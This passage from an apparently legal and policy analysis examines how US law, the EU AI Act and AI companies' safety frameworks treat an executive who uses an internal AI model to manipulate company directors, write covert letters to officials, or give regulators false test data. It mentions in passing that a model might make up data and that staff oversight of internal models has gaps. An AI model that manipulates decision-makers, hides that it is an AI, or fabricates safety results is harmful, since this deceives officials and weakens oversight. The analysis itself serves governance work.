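| Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it | Yes, even if only the insider uses it |
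| The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Probably, because it lies about who it is |
| The techniques materially distort behaviour, by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision and leading to one they wouldn't otherwise have made | Hard to prove |
| The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to | Depends on what follows from the vote |

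The condition on distorted behaviour is difficult because it requires knowing what the director would have done otherwise. Suppose that a private system raises each opponent's chance of switching sides from 5% to 10%, as in the earlier examples, and never dissuades anyone who would have switched without it. Half of the directors who switch would then have switched anyway, so the chance that the system caused any one director's switch is (0.10 − 0.05) / 0.10, or 50%. Evidence about averages could show that the system works without showing that it changed a particular director's vote.

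Significant harm is a separate requirement, and the Act's preamble refers to harm to physical or psychological health or to financial interests. A vote that bankrupts a company's pension fund might qualify, but one that keeps a mediocre chief executive in her job might not. Gradual concentration of power is harder to fit into this test because each decision may do little damage by itself.

The ban also applies more clearly to a chatbot that manipulates people directly than to an AI system that only gives advice. If an AI system recommends a deceptive tactic and an executive carries it out herself, a court might decide that she, rather than the system, deployed the technique. Someone who uses private AI only for advice could therefore escape the ban with a plan that would be illegal for a chatbot to carry out.

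According to the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, the ban allows companies to experiment with techniques that could be manipulative while they research and develop a system. This exemption ends once they put the system into service, and it doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. An AI company could thus lawfully build a highly manipulative model in its laboratory, but the research exemption wouldn't cover a trial on real officials. Paul, Weiss notes that the guidelines are not binding but are likely to persuade courts.

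The exemption for personal use doesn't help her either, because it excludes professional use. The ban also covers open-source systems. Companies that supply general-purpose chatbots must take reasonable steps to prevent manipulation that is likely to cause significant harm, and companies that use them mustn't bypass the safeguards. But the Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which would exempt some of the government projects where exclusive access is most likely.

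### What AI companies' own rules cover

Under its Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks from its models, OpenAI originally tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and autonomy. Tracked risks have thresholds that trigger safeguards. In April 2025 the company dropped persuasion from the list, so greater persuasiveness alone would no longer trigger those safeguards. It said it would instead handle the risk through its rules on model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

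In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, with a threshold for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings. The same update extended safety reviews to large internal deployments, but only for models that could speed up AI research. A model that was dangerous only because it could manipulate people would therefore mainly face review before external release.

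The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary but helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act. It lists harmful manipulation, whether of large populations or of high-stakes decision-makers, among four risks that developers of the most capable models should always assess. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. The Act's duties for these models begin when a company puts a model on the EU market, so they may not apply to one used only inside the company.

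Usage policies are even less likely to restrain an executive. Customers accept these policies, and the company enforces them by monitoring accounts and closing those that break the rules. An executive using an internal model may have no customer account, and the staff who would enforce the rules may report to her. Forethought's concern that a chief executive could demand unmonitored access applies here too. A board could adopt a rule that binds everyone, with logs that she can't delete and an enforcer who reports to the directors, but the company, rather than the police, would usually handle violations.

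### Four test cases

The four cases below differ mainly in whether anyone lies, and to whom.

| Case | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A true but one-sided memo to directors | Lawful unless it hides a material fact or interest | Mostly a question of national company law |
| Private rehearsal on a simulated director | Lawful unless it misuses confidential records | Lawful with a valid basis under data protection law |
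| A covert chatbot writing to officials | Often lawful unless it impersonates real people or gives an agency false facts | Probably unlawful if it hides that it is AI |
| False data given to a regulator | A federal crime if knowing, wilful and material | Unlawful, with fines under the AI Act |

Suppose the executive's AI writes a six-page memo of accurate reasons to keep her and leaves out the arguments against. This is ordinary advocacy, and the directors can ask for the other side. If she also leaves out a private warning from the auditor, she has probably breached her duty of candour, even though every sentence in the memo is true. Mindbody similarly told its shareholders that Stollmeyer had given Vista a "general overview" of the business, but not that he had invited talks about a sale. Valihura explains that a company that describes part of a deal's history to shareholders must describe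 that history fully and fairly.

She probably doesn't have to disclose that AI wrote the memo, just as she wouldn't have to name a speechwriter. But if she used a powerful model that the board doesn't know the company has, hiding the model might be a more serious breach than anything in the memo, because its existence could matter to many of the board's decisions.

Rehearsing with a simulated director deceives nobody, and Article 5 can hardly apply when the real director never meets the system. The legal risk comes from the data. Delaware's rule against using a position of trust for private ends could cover an executive who uses the company's confidential files in a campaign to save her job. In the EU, she would need a legal basis for processing the director's personal data and would normally have to tell him about it, which would end the secrecy. She would face much less legal risk if she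 used only public speeches and her own memory.

The same letter can be lawful or unlawful depending on who appears to have sent it. A company may use AI to write to a senator in its own name. Hiding the author isn't automatically illegal, because American law protects some anonymous advocacy, as the Supreme Court held in a 1995 case about unsigned leaflets. But signing the letter with a real constituent's name without permission can break state impersonation laws and, if the letter goes to a federal agency, possibly the false-statements law.

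The people who order an influence campaign may escape penalties even when the firms that carry it out are punished. In 2021, New York's attorney general reported that a campaign funded by broadband companies had submitted millions of comments on a 2017 Federal Communications Commission proposal, using people's names without their consent. Three marketing firms paid $4.4 million in penalties. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud.

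In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act requires AI systems that interact directly with people to disclose that they are AI, unless this is obvious. This rule is easier to apply than Article 5 because nobody has to prove distorted behavior or harm. But it may not apply if an employee copies a chatbot's text into an email and sends it to an official himself, even though the official reads the same words.

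If the executive knowingly gives a federal agency false data showing that an unreleased model failed a test of dangerous abilities, and the data could affect the agency's decision, she commits a crime, whether or not AI helped her invent it. If the AI made up the data and she believed it, she probably lacked the intent the crime requires. California also forbids leading AI developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for companies that give authorities incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request.

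Enforcement is the weak point, because an agency that can't test the model has to learn of the lie from someone else. An employee might report it, or an auditor might find it. But the Illinois audits only check whether a company follows its own safety plan, so they might never cover the figures she gave the agency.
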